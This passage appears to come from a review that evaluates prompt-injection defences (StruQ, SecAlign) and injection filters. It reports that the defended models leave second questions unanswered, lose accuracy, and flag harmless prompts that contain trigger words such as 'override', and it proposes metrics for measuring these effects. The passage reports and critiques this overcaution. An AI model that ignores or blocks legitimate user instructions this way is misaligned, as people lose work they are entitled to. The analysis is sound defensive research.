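| Mistral | None | 45.5% | 2.7% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 29.9% | 2.4% | 19.1% | 62.2% |
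| Mistral | SecAlign | 30.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 89.6% |

The defended models often don't answer the second question. Injections in the training data tend to come late in the prompt, so the models may have learned to ignore whatever comes second.

The first question reveals a less obvious loss. With either defence, Mistral's accuracy falls by about 15 points, which is most of its advantage over guessing (25%), even though it leaves slightly fewer questions unanswered. Li and colleagues also found that Llama 3 with StruQ writes much shorter answers, which suggests that it reasons less before answering.

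The Llama 3 prompt weakens the comparison because it puts the second question in a separate slot labelled "input". StruQ trains models not to follow instructions in the data, so ignoring a question there may be the intended behaviour. The Mistral prompt has no such slot, so its results are better evidence.

The undefended models may also have had an easier test because, according to the paper's method section, they answered each question on its own. Part of the loss could therefore come from asking two questions at once. A further test avoids this problem by giving Mistral five questions at a time, with and without StruQ. The undefended model kept answering, but the defended one answered far less often from the second question on.

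The other two benchmarks are less informative. For Llama 3, accuracy on the science questions of GPQA, averaged over both positions, fell from 30% to 16% with StruQ and to 25% with SecAlign. For Mistral, it fell from 23% to 12% and 13% respectively, but Mistral was already no better than guessing before the defences. On AIME, a mathematics competition, every model scored zero with or without a defence, so accuracy could not fall, but the share of unanswered questions rose to as much as 40% in second position.

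Li and colleagues also claim that the defences generalise poorly to new topics. The accuracies they give for this claim are averages of the results from the position experiment, except for one figure that doesn't match, so they are not independent evidence about topics.

#### Trigger words and matched controls

Words such as "override" are common in attacks but also have harmless uses. Li and colleagues tested five filters that classify a prompt before the model sees it. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each filter flagged. The last two columns use the same 113 prompts, with and without their trigger words.

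| Filter | Ordinary prompts | With three trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure is the difference between LakeraGuard's first two columns. The two columns use different prompts, and each prompt in the second contains three trigger words. Removing those words from the same prompts lowers LakeraGuard's rate by 11 points, so most of the 49-point difference has another cause. For ProtectAIv2, the words account for 30 points of the 40-point difference.

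A matched control would show whether these particular words matter or whether any unusual word has the same effect. Li and colleagues describe inserting a random technical term of similar length and grammatical type. They state that the random term does not raise refusals, but they publish no figures.

FMOPS and Deepset flag about two thirds of ordinary harmless prompts, so they are close to the trivial filter. Even ProtectAIv2's 13.8% false-positive rate would be a serious problem for an agent. If the filter checks five harmless documents during a task and its errors are independent, it flags at least one of them 52% of the time.

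The effect on the trained models was smaller. Without a defence, Llama 3 flagged 8 of the 113 prompts, compared with 14 with StruQ and 18 with SecAlign. Mistral with SecAlign flagged none. In this test the models only classified prompts as attacks or not, so the figures don't show how often they would refuse to follow the prompts.

### The minimum set of numbers

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of filters against jailbreaks, proposes reporting attack success, the share of harmless queries blocked, the added delay and the added memory. These numbers would show if a filter flags everything, but they would not show SmoothLLM's wrong answers on PIQA or Mistral's on MMLU, because nothing blocked those questions. A report therefore also needs the accuracy of the answers, and every number has to come from the same version of the defence at the same settings.

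| What to report | Prompt filter or smoothing | Defence for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, defence off and on | Share of safe prompts passed, and accuracy of the answers | Share of user tasks solved without an attack |
| Protection, defence off and on | Share of harmful prompts stopped; for a certificate, the kind and size of change it covers | Attack success rate, including attacks designed for this defence |
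| Ordinary work during an attack | Not applicable if the attacker writes the whole prompt | Share of user tasks solved without harmful side effects |
| Harmless inputs that resemble attacks | Share flagged, with matched controls | Share of tasks solved when documents contain trigger words or legitimate instructions |
| Running cost | Added time per prompt | Added time and model calls per task |
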